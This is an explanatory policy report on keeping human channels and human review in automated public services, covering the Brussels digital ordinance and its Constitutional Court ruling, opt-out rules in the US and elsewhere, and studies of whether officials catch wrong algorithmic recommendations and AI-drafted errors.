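The Constitution protects people against losing a benefit without due process, meaning fair procedure. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula Idaho used to set their care budgets. The state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it gathered for the formula because data were missing or implausible. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the system violated due process and ordered the state to fix it, test it regularly, and give people a fairer chance to challenge the results. The order comes close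 to requiring the well-tested machine that Aziz Huq recommends. It didn't require an official to set each budget before the formula did.

An older case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), gives stronger protection to people who already receive welfare. The Supreme Court held that a state must offer them a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before it stops their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require the same for disability benefits. It told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interests, including cost. Evidence that an agency's software is often wrong would therefore strengthen a claimant's case for a hearing before the money stops. But even where *Goldberg* applies, the claimant normally has to request the hearing by the deadline in the agency's letter.

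## When must a public body keep a counter, a telephone line or a postal route?

If an American welfare agency takes hearing requests only through a website that a claimant can't use, she loses her chance of a hearing before the payments stop. A right to a human decision or appeal therefore often depends on a human channel. The law on channels has developed separately from the law on human decisions and appeals, mostly from arguments about websites and apps. Brussels has an unusually detailed rule, which Belgium's Constitutional Court has examined.

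### What Brussels guarantees

Early in 2024, three Brussels legislatures passed a joint ordinance on the digital transition of public authorities, covering regional and municipal offices. New procedures must be available online, and authorities have five years to convert existing ones, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's web page for residents, *"Digital Brussels" joint decree and ordinance*. People can withdraw their consent to digital communication at any time.

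Article 13 of the ordinance protects people who have trouble with the online route. Its main rules are:

1. Authorities must help people with online procedures and provide an alternative to them.
2. At a minimum, they must offer a physical reception, a telephone service and contact by post.
3. They may use other measures instead if these give people at least an equal level of service.
4. They need not meet requirements that would be a disproportionate burden, provided they assess the burden first and document the assessment.

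Opening hours must also suit the service and the people who use it.

The first draft was weaker because it required post plus a counter "and/or" a telephone service, according to the Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheid Nr. 126/2025* (2025), the German text of the court's judgment. In August 2023 the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, warned that moving services online could indirectly discriminate against people because of disability, age, wealth, social origin or gender. It asked the drafters to justify letting authorities choose between a counter and a telephone line. The final text uses "and", so it requires both.

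In the same opinion, the Council of State suggested the exception for disproportionate burdens. It proposed the exception for technical adaptations, since no website can suit every kind of disability. The drafters extended it to cover assistance with online procedures and the alternatives to them.

Sixteen organisations asked the Constitutional Court to annul the third and fourth rules. They included the literacy group Lire et Écrire, disability and anti-poverty groups, and trade unions. Unia, Belgium's equal opportunities body, intervened on their side. They feared that authorities could use the third rule to close counters and the fourth to abandon every non-digital route. The ordinance didn't define a disproportionate burden, so an authority might simply say that a counter cost too much. The Brussels Times' *Digitalisation of Brussels public services fuels fears of citizens' exclusion*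 reported that almost 40% of the region's residents had difficulty with digital systems, and that 70% of low-skilled residents were digitally vulnerable.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

On 25 September 2025 the Cour constitutionnelle rejected the challenge, on condition that authorities interpret both rules narrowly. Its summary, *Communiqué de presse Arrêt 126/2025* (2025), describes the counter, telephone and post as a cumulative "triple guarantee".

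Under the court's first condition, any substitute must be non-digital and give people at least as good a service as each of the three channels. The Brussels authorities gave mobile services, local drop-in sessions and partnerships with other public bodies as examples. A municipality could therefore replace its counter with sessions in a library if they served residents equally well, but presumably not with a video kiosk.

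The second condition limits the exception for disproportionate burdens. An authority can use the exception to avoid providing some help with online procedures, or an alternative to some of them, but not to give up the triple guarantee or an equivalent.

The organisations lost the case but got most of what they wanted, though not a constitutional right to a counter. The Verfassungsgerichtshof held that the Constitution prescribes no particular form of non-digital access but requires measures sufficient for equal access. The Constitution would not allow a system that excluded vulnerable people because it lacked a non-digital route. A future Brussels legislature could choose a different mix of channels, but it would need a good reason to reduce existing protection significantly.

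The judgment also leaves some doubt about what people can get done at the counter. If an authority can refuse an alternative to a particular online procedure but must keep its counter open, the clerk might only help a resident fill in the web form. That would be little use to someone who wants to hand over payslips and get a receipt. The resident could argue that she had been denied effective access. But she might have to go to court, because the judges left it to authorities and other courts to work out what an equal level of service means.

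The final text also does not say who must answer the telephone. The first draft promised contact with "an official of the public authority", but Article 13 now mentions only "a telephone service". The case was about websites, so the court did not consider a line answered by an AI voice system. Such a line probably doesn't count, though an authority might claim that it does. The purpose is to give people a route that isn't digital, and the Brussels-Capital Region tells authorities that people must be able to deal with an agent.

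The same web page tells residents they have a right to "at least one alternative", which is less than the court said they have. A resident who relied on the page might settle for a postal address when she is also entitled to a counter.

### One channel or three?

The Brussels ordinance doesn't bind Belgium's federal services. In October 2025 federal ministers approved a preliminary draft law from Vanessa Matz, the minister for digital affairs. It would require every federal service to offer at least one non-digital way to contact it and complete procedures, at no extra cost, according to SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Obligation de mise à disposition d'un moyen de communication non numérique* (2025). Matz had already proposed a free non-digital alternative to public websites and apps when she was a member of parliament, in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 19 juillet 2018*.

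Under the draft, the channel could be a counter, a telephone service or the post, according to The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister*. A federal office with only a postal address would therefore comply, although the press presented the draft as a right to physical contact. A federal department would monitor compliance and report on it annually.

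In January 2026, 429 organisations signed an open letter calling for public bodies to keep a counter, a telephone line and a postal route, and in March the minister's office agreed to argue for all three, according to Lire et Ecrire's *PV Atelier Loi Matz*, the minutes of a campaign workshop. The other governing parties had not yet agreed. At the end of March the draft law was still waiting for its second reading in government, and campaigners hoped parliament would vote on it before 21 July.

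A similar dispute in Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking south, was about the word "or" in a draft decree that required a counter, a telephone service "or" contact by post. Lire et Ecrire's *Une victoire pour la mobilisation citoyenne et associative* (2024) reports that the decree passed with an amendment that keeps physical counters.

The government responsible for French-language education and culture at first planned to require only one channel. It argued that it had few direct dealings with the public and couldn't impose three channels on all the bodies it oversees. That argument is reasonable for a body that hardly anyone needs to visit, but much weaker for an office that pays people's rent, because the three channels help different people. Someone who reads poorly gains little from a postal address, a deaf tenant can't use an ordinary telephone line, and a housebound tenant can't reach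 the counter.

Post can also be too slow. Suppose a tenant has ten days left to send her payslips and isn't sure which months the office wants. If a letter takes two days each way and the office takes a week to reply, she gets her answer on day 11. A telephone call could settle the question in five minutes.

### The American right to opt out

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats human channels as a question about automated systems and describes two protections. The first lets people opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative before anything has gone wrong. The second gives them a human fallback when the system fails, makes a mistake or produces a result they want to contest.

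The opt-out applies only "where appropriate", which depends on what people can reasonably expect in the circumstances, on accessibility and on the need to protect them from especially harmful effects. Where the opt-out applies, the Blueprint says people should receive a short, clear notice of it, the human route should be timely and not unreasonably burdensome, and nobody should be worse off for choosing it. In one of its examples, people in Colorado needed a smartphone to prove their identity before they could get unemployment benefits, and no human alternative was readily available.

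How quickly a person is available as a fallback should depend on the harm the system can cause. If it can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, a person should be available at once or, where possible, before the harm occurs. A reviewer's new decision must also take effect throughout the system, and the agency must undo the consequences of the old one. In the invented housing-benefit office, the agency would have to restore the tenant's payments and also remove any mark on her file for failing to report a job.

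A tenant can sensibly opt out of the chatbot and speak to a clerk, but she can't have the same freedom to opt out of the fraud score, because people committing fraud would be the first to use it. The fallback therefore matters more to her when the tool is a fraud score.

M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum, made part of this binding. Agencies using AI that affected people's rights had to "maintain options to opt-out for AI-enabled decisions". The duty had limits, including an exemption for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

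Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the duty, though some obtained extensions, and M-25-21 dropped the opt-out on 3 April 2025. Friedler and Selbst point out that many of the cuts in M-25-21 are hard to interpret, because its drafters also seem to have wanted a shorter document. They consider the removal of the opt-out more telling, because M-25-21 also dropped the duty to notify people harmed by an AI decision, and they see both cuts as a move away from individual rights and towards risk management.

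People affected by a high-impact system can still seek a human review afterwards, but they can't insist on dealing with a person from the start. The opt-out was binding for only about four months, which is too short to show whether many people would have used it.

### Other ways to write the rule

Some places put the principle in a constitution. EDRi's *German petition calls for a fundamental right* reports that residents of Geneva have had a constitutional right to an offline life since July 2023. It also quotes Article 14 of the constitution of Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany. Under that article, the state must ensure "personal, written and electronic access" to its agencies and courts, and nobody may be disadvantaged because of the route they choose.

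Schleswig-Holstein's wording is much more useful to a claimant than the phrase "an offline life", which expresses a broad principle but doesn't specify whether an office must run a counter or a telephone line. Schleswig-Holstein's article names the routes and forbids penalties for using them, although it doesn't mention the telephone and binds only the state's own authorities.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, took a narrower approach in June 2022. It ruled that the government could require foreigners to apply online for residence permits, but only if it helped those who had difficulty and provided another route for people who still couldn't apply. The ruling protected applicants whose documents the website wouldn't accept, but not those who merely preferred paper.

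In 2023 French deputies debated a bill that went further. The text the Assemblée nationale adopted would have guaranteed every user the right to contact and be received by a person trained for the job, though that vote alone did not make it law. In the *Troisième séance du jeudi 30 novembre 2023* (2023), an opponent objected that a physical presence for every service ignored people's changing needs, and preferred a digital service backed by help in person or by telephone.

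In California, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message. It must also explain how to contact a human employee, or link to a web page that does. The disclaimer must come at the start of a letter, stay visible throughout a chat, and be spoken at the beginning and end of a call. FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* gives the text of the rule as of January 2025.

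If the invented office were a Californian state agency, its chatbot would have had to give the tenant a way to reach an employee, who might have told her that the deadline was a month, not six weeks. But the office could comply by printing a web address in a letter to someone with no internet access. The rule also doesn't require anyone to answer within a set time or to have the power to fix a mistake.

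These rules cover different things:

| Rule | What a person can rely on | What it was written about |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels ordinance | A counter, telephone and post, or an equally good non-digital route | Online services |
| Belgian federal draft, October 2025 | At least one non-digital channel, at no extra cost | Online services |
| Geneva's constitution | An offline life | Digital life in general |
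| Schleswig-Holstein's constitution | Access in person, in writing and electronically, with no disadvantage | Access to agencies and courts |
| Conseil d'État ruling | Help, and another route if that fails | Online residence permit applications |
| California's code | Details for reaching a human employee | Generative AI messages |
| US Blueprint (not binding) | An opt-out where appropriate, and a human fallback | Automated systems |
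| M-25-21 | Human review and, where appropriate, an appeal | High-impact federal AI |

Most of the binding rules on channels therefore let people avoid a website, but not necessarily AI. A tenant in Brussels can bring her payslips to a counter, but the clerk may scan them into a system that scores her claim just as it would score an online one.

### Who should be able to choose?

Most of these rules don't specify whether a human channel is only for people who can't use the digital one or also for people who don't want to use it. German campaigners and politicians disagree about this.

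The privacy group Digitalcourage wants a right to choose, and began its campaign with companies rather than benefits offices. Germany's main postal company had introduced parcel lockers that people could open only with its app, and the national railway asked customers who bought saver tickets at a counter for an email address or mobile number. The railway's app also contained trackers that users could not refuse. Someone may be able to use such an app but still object to the data it collects.

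Digitalcourage gave members of parliament a petition with 70,111 signatures in May 2026, according to its *70.111 Unterschriften gegen Digitalzwang überreicht*. The petition asks for a sentence in Article 3 of the German constitution under which nobody may be disadvantaged for not using digital means of access. The governing parties, by contrast, aim for "digital only" administrative services in their coalition agreement.

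Politicians from four parties welcomed the petition, but they didn't all support the same right. Joachim Ebmeyer, a Christian Democrat, wants digital services to be the norm, with proportionate alternatives where people would otherwise be excluded. Wiebke Esdar of the Social Democrats, who are also in government, called for reliable non-digital alternatives, especially for state services. Under Ebmeyer's version, an office could ask a tenant why she needs the counter, which the campaigners' version wouldn't allow.

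Initiative D21, a non-profit network of about 140 companies and organisations, opposes a right to non-digital services. In heise online's *Initiative D21 wants "Digital Only" with help for offline users*, the network argues that such a right would preserve inefficient duplicate systems and waste resources. Its president, Marc Reinhardt, called a right to analogue services "an invitation to stagnation". The network proposes making digital services the legal standard and helping people use them. It argues that authorities would be under more pressure to make a service simple if everyone had to use it.

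The proposal has merits. Paper forms exclude people too, and the money spent on typing up those forms could pay for someone to sit with claimants and help them. If that help were good, many people who now struggle would get their benefits faster. It could also reach people who have never dared to ask at a counter.

Pressure on an authority works only if the people affected can exert it, and tenants who can't use a website are often the least able to campaign for a better one. At a counter, a queue of people with the same problem shows managers which web page to fix. If the counter closes, some of those people will stop claiming, which may make the website's statistics look better.

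Digital-only services also fail when the software won't accept a true answer, which help with typing can't fix. The office would still need staff who could record the answer and process the claim another way, so it would have to keep part of the second system that Initiative D21 wants to remove.

For public benefits, letting people choose freely between online and offline services is better than making them show that they need an offline one. A test of need would require staff to judge people's reading, eyesight, equipment and confidence, and would put off those ashamed to explain their difficulties. An office can still encourage people to go online by making the website quicker. The case for free choice is weaker for services that people seldom need urgently, or where almost every user is a business. Brussels lets authorities drop the offline alternative for procedures that people carry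 out for their work.

### What makes a human channel real?

An office can advertise a telephone number and still be impossible to reach. The documents explaining the Brussels ordinance state that authorities may adapt their existing physical services only if the result is at least as good as before, including in waiting time. An authority can compare waiting times only if it measured them before it moved the service online.

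An average can hide long waits. If 90 callers wait five minutes and ten wait an hour and a half, the average is 13.5 minutes. The White House therefore asked agencies to publish the longest wait as well as the average. Neither figure would include people who hang up, so an office should also report how many calls it never answers.

Opening hours can exclude people in the same way. A counter that opens from ten to twelve on weekdays is little use to the tenant if she works mornings in a shop. Opening late one evening a week might help her more than several extra mornings.

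The office also has to avoid penalising people who choose to deal with a person. The Belgian federal draft rules out an extra fee, but delay is a less visible penalty. If the office pays online claims in two weeks and paper claims in six, a tenant who uses paper could fall a month behind with her rent. A fraud score could also be higher for paper claims if past ones contained more errors. Reviewers should check whether the score uses the claim's format, because nobody at the counter would know.

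The most important condition is that staff can settle the case. During Robodebt, people could telephone, but officers had instructions to send them back to the website. In the invented office, a clerk would need to be able to accept late payslips, lift a suspension and correct the record. France has expanded its France Services centres, where people can get help with several public services, from 460 in 2020 to 2,561 in 2023. Such shared centres bring help closer to people, but if their staff can't change a decision, claimants also need a quick route to someone who can. (Whether call-centre staff give more accurate answers than chatbots is a separate question.)

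### What it costs, and who uses it

The evidence on cost is thin, and much of the argument relies on assertion. The UK Government estimated in 2012 that a digital transaction cost about a twentieth as much as one by telephone, a thirtieth as much as one by post and a fiftieth as much as one in person. Those ratios are old and compare averages. A quick online renewal is cheaper than an hour spent helping someone whose rent payments have stopped, but the website might not be able to handle the second case.

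The cost per visit can also mislead. Suppose the invented office opens its counter for 20 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, with one clerk who costs £30 an hour:

| | Before most people went online | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 3,000 | 600 |
| Cost of the counter | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Cost per visit | £10 | £50 |

A manager could report that each visit now costs five times as much, although the office still spends the same £5 a year for each of its 6,000 households. The complaint about duplicate systems is partly right, since the office pays for a quiet counter as well as a website. It could keep the counter open while sharing premises with another service or having the clerk process claims between visits.

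Evidence about users is no better. The minister behind the Belgian federal draft said 40% of Belgians aged 16 to 74 were digitally vulnerable, while Initiative D21 classes 15% of Germans as "digital avoiders". These figures measure different things, and neither shows how many people use a counter. Some people who struggle online ask a relative or neighbour for help instead of going to a counter, and confident internet users may visit one because their case is complicated.

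The White House asked agencies to publish statistics on who chooses a human alternative, which would help to answer this question. Authorities in Brussels could provide some of the missing evidence on cost, because they must document their assessment whenever they claim that a requirement is a disproportionate burden. However, Article 13 doesn't require them to publish these assessments.

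## Do officials catch and correct wrong automated recommendations?

Reaching a caseworker instead of a website helps a tenant only if the caseworker can tell when the software is wrong. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that officials cannot do this, although most rules on human oversight assume they can.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

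Green collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. The documents rarely cite evidence that officials who are allowed to reject bad recommendations can tell which ones are bad.

The studies Green reviews suggest that people often misjudge automated recommendations, trusting them too much or too little. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US, by contrast, often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

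The way agencies choose software makes wrong recommendations harder to catch. An agency usually adopts a scoring system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

If officials can't catch the errors, requiring their oversight can do harm, because it reassures the public about a system that is still faulty. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who use it. Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. But the department's leaders had chosen the software, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

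Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a score estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score can improve sentencing only if judges are allowed to change some sentences because of it.

Green would instead require an agency to publish a written justification before it uses an algorithm. The agency would first address whether the use is acceptable at all, then how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. For a decision that needs little discretion, Green would accept a well-tested algorithm with light supervision. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, Green would have people decide alone. In mixed cases,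 people would also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to test the people and the software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

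Caseworkers in the hypothetical housing-benefit office would have to make better decisions with the fraud score than without it, on cases where the office already knew the correct answer. This test is stricter than the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to reject a result. A small council would struggle to afford such a trial for every tool, but councils that use the same score could share one.

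### What the experiments found

In the experiment closest to benefits work, *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A randomly chosen control group worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could control how many were wrong.

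| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Correct suggestions helped caseworkers a great deal, but caseworkers were poor at telling them from wrong ones. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 in 100 caseworkers would answer such a question correctly on their own, about 25 would after seeing a wrong suggestion.

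Caseworkers also rejected many right answers. On hard questions, those whose suggestions were all correct scored 65%, compared with 22% for those working alone, so they still rejected the right answer about a third of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", which began when about 80% of suggestions were right. A chatbot that a company had built for Los Angeles caseworkers scored 85% on the same questions, so the problem could arise with existing tools.

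The researchers deliberately made the questions difficult and asked participants not to look anything up. A caseworker could consult the manual, so the experiment probably understates how many errors staff would catch if they had time to check. Another limitation is that the participants advise applicants rather than decide claims.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether overseers stop software from discriminating. The study, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

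The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 460 professionals made decisions without AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

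The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair AI. Those using the generic AI favoured men instead, and also discriminated against Italians.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A manager who saw this much disagreement might conclude that staff were judging independently, even though the software's bias still affected whom they chose.

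The task was artificial and the participants worked for companies, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a benefits office, but the interviews that followed are still relevant. Participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment on the same problem, in which people chose job candidates after seeing neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions.

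Officials may also accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this and for automation bias in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

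The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody can check it without results from before the scandal, and the effect may fade.

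These findings show only that an algorithm was no more persuasive than an expert. People may defer too much to both, so the findings don't show that people catch wrong advice.

The evidence on judges is mixed too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites a laboratory study in which advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases, and a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Similarly, a few caseworkers could usually be right when they override a recommendation, even if the average for their whole office doesn't show it.

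### When a fault gave staff the wrong scores

Green acknowledges a study in which staff corrected many of an algorithm's errors. That study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examined the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. It labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

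Some of the scores were wrong because the software sometimes received a zero instead of the true figure when it looked up certain facts, such as a family's past contact with child welfare services. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. Deliberately showing staff false scores about real children would be unethical, so this fault provided unusually good evidence. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

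Screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations of families with scores that were too low led the county to open a case, compared with 15% for the other families.

Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that should not have had the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all cases that had it. Not investigating a correctly labelled case isn't necessarily a mistake, since the score covers only one kind of risk and the screener may have other good reasons.

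Call screeners had information that the model lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and they could see the correct entries in the original records. If a caller mentioned an investigation from the year before that the score had missed, the screener could look up the file and find it. The screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that they couldn't vary these conditions to see which mattered. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Even a "right" score is only a prediction, so the study shows that staff could work around faulty data, but it doesn't show that they could predict better than a working model.

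A randomised trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence that staff and a risk score can work well together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families had come to the attention of one county's child protection service. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and they could consult the score for a random selection of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. A broader index of harm was also lower, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

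The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. The score summarised a family's history and took no account of the new allegation, which someone had already read aloud to the team. Notes from the meetings suggest that when social workers had this summary, they paid more attention to what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to estimate this because they could not, legally or practically, include a group in which the algorithm alone made the decisions.

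Staff in both counties had information that the software lacked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles could check a suggestion only against their memory. This difference probably explains much of why oversight worked better in the two child-protection studies. It also means that Green's conclusion is too strong for jobs where staff learn something on their own, such as by talking to the person.

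### Why a better system is harder to correct

Officials who catch many errors can still make results worse by also rejecting recommendations that were right. Suppose software recommends whether to suspend or continue each of 1,000 payments, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. Officials correct 40% of the wrong ones, which leaves 60. They also overturn 5% of the 900 right ones, which adds 45. That makes 105 errors, five more than if nobody had checked.

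If the officials' two rates stay the same, the result depends on how often the software is wrong:

| Wrong at first | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong after review | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 67% |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 47% |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 14% |

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if officials correct more than they add. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that officials correct, and *s* the share of right ones that they spoil, the condition is:

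*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

More than half of the overrides must be right. With the rates in the example, that happens only if the software is wrong in more than one case in nine.

An official should therefore respond to the same degree of doubt differently depending on the system. With the worst system in the table, the official's doubts are right two times in three, but with the best they are right only one time in seven. To improve on the best system while still correcting 40% of its errors, officials could overturn no more than seven of its 980 right recommendations. That is a seventh as many as they overturn now, so they would need definite evidence, such as a payslip that contradicted the recorded income, rather than a vague feeling that something was off.

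The same thing happened in the Los Angeles experiment. The best chatbots got at most two of 45 questions wrong, but caseworkers who saw their suggestions still got about a quarter wrong.

The rates at which officials override right and wrong recommendations won't stay the same when the software changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people's reliance on a system varies with how accurate they believe or observe it to be. If a better system makes staff more trusting, they will override fewer right recommendations but also catch fewer wrong ones. An office that replaces its software has to measure both rates again.

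The condition also treats all errors as equally harmful. With the best system, officials add about six errors for each one they correct, so review still reduces total harm if a correction prevents more than six times the harm a new error causes. That could be true if officials override the software only to stop suspensions, because wrongly stopping a tenant's rent money does far more harm than paying it for an extra month by mistake. The office could let caseworkers cancel a suspension on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence before they impose one that the software didn't recommend.

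### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence from Allegheny and Colorado gives the best support to providing officials with independent information. A caseworker in the housing-benefit office would need to see the original payslips and be able to phone the tenant, not just see a screen that repeats the data behind the score.

Explaining a score to caseworkers doesn't ensure that they will spot a mistake. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had added to an applicant's grade, but the bias still affected their choices. A tenant still needs an explanation so that she can challenge a decision.

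Officials can also judge the case before they see the score. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that judging first made people less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't. But people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require this step, so staff may resist or skip it. With a very accurate system, judging first could also do harm if officials became attached to their first answers and rejected more correct recommendations. The Colorado teams used a milder version, in which they heard the allegation before anyone looked up the score but didn't have to commit to a decision.

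Seeded test cases are files with a known answer that managers mix into the normal work, mainly to measure oversight. There is little evidence that they improve it. Staff could also train on them, but Green cites studies in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. The office could use closed claims from earlier years, with the names changed, and ensure that no result reached a real tenant. It would have to include both right and wrong recommendations, because otherwise staff could pass by rejecting everything.

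The test also has to be fairly large. Suppose caseworkers correct 20 of 50 wrong recommendations and wrongly change ten of 200 right ones, giving the rates of 40% and 5% used above. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54% for corrections and from 2% to 8% for wrong changes. If the software is wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, caseworkers could then be preventing dozens of errors on balance or adding dozens. Offices with the same software and procedures could pool their results to get a larger sample.

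Simpler checks can reveal officials who aren't reviewing anything. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits that look for approvals made too fast for anyone to have read the file, and for officials who never override the software or seem to do so at random. But officials may override it rarely because it is usually right. If it is wrong in 20 cases out of 1,000, a target of overriding 10% of its recommendations would force officials to override at least 80 correct ones.

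There is good reason to give staff more time, but little evidence on how much they need. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance on automation. Social workers in Colorado had only minutes for each family, but about five social workers were in the room. The office could give some caseworkers four minutes for each test file and others ten, then compare how many errors each group corrected and introduced.

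Protecting staff who override recommendations is sensible, though nobody has shown how much difference it makes. Allegheny's screeners rejected a third of the mandatory labels even though doing so required a supervisor's approval, while the Colorado teams faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. Protected staff should still have to explain their decisions, since De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. Requiring written reasons only for overrides makes agreement the easier choice, so an office could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions.

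The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. This would give caseworkers whose overrides were mostly wrong a reason to be more selective, and those who were usually right could help train the others.

All of these remedies depend on staff being able to judge a claim without the software, so they would work less well if staff lost that skill through lack of practice. Deciding some claims unaided every month should help caseworkers keep the skill, and would also show how accurate they are on their own. They would need this practice anyway to prepare for a system failure.

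The office would have to repeat its tests because habits and staff change. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations when they first received it, then gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Allegheny's screeners had worked without scores before receiving them, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch the same mistakes.

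## Can staff catch hallucinated answers and documents?

Allegheny's call screeners could compare a risk score with the records behind it. Staff reviewing an AI-written letter have many more statements to check, and when a chatbot answers the public directly, no staff member checks the answer first.

### Why a false sentence is easy to miss

Unlike a score, which is a single number, a decision letter can contain a dozen statements of fact, and a false one reads just like the rest. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a car or finding medical advice. They note that people in the middle of a task rarely question a statement unless something prompts them.

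Suppose the drafting tool in the invented housing-benefit office writes letters with 12 statements of fact each, and 1% of those statements are false. If the errors are independent, about 11% of letters (1 − 0.99¹²) will contain at least one. A caseworker with forty letters to sign would have four or five that contain an error. Checking every statement against the file, at 30 seconds each, would take four hours. Just reading the letters through would be much quicker, but could miss false statements that make sense.

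A sentence written by AI is in one respect easier to check than a risk score. If it says a tenant changed jobs, her file can show whether she did, whereas the file can't prove that a 40% risk was the wrong number. The caseworker still has to realise that the sentence needs checking. Omissions are harder to catch because a missing condition leaves nothing on the page to look up.

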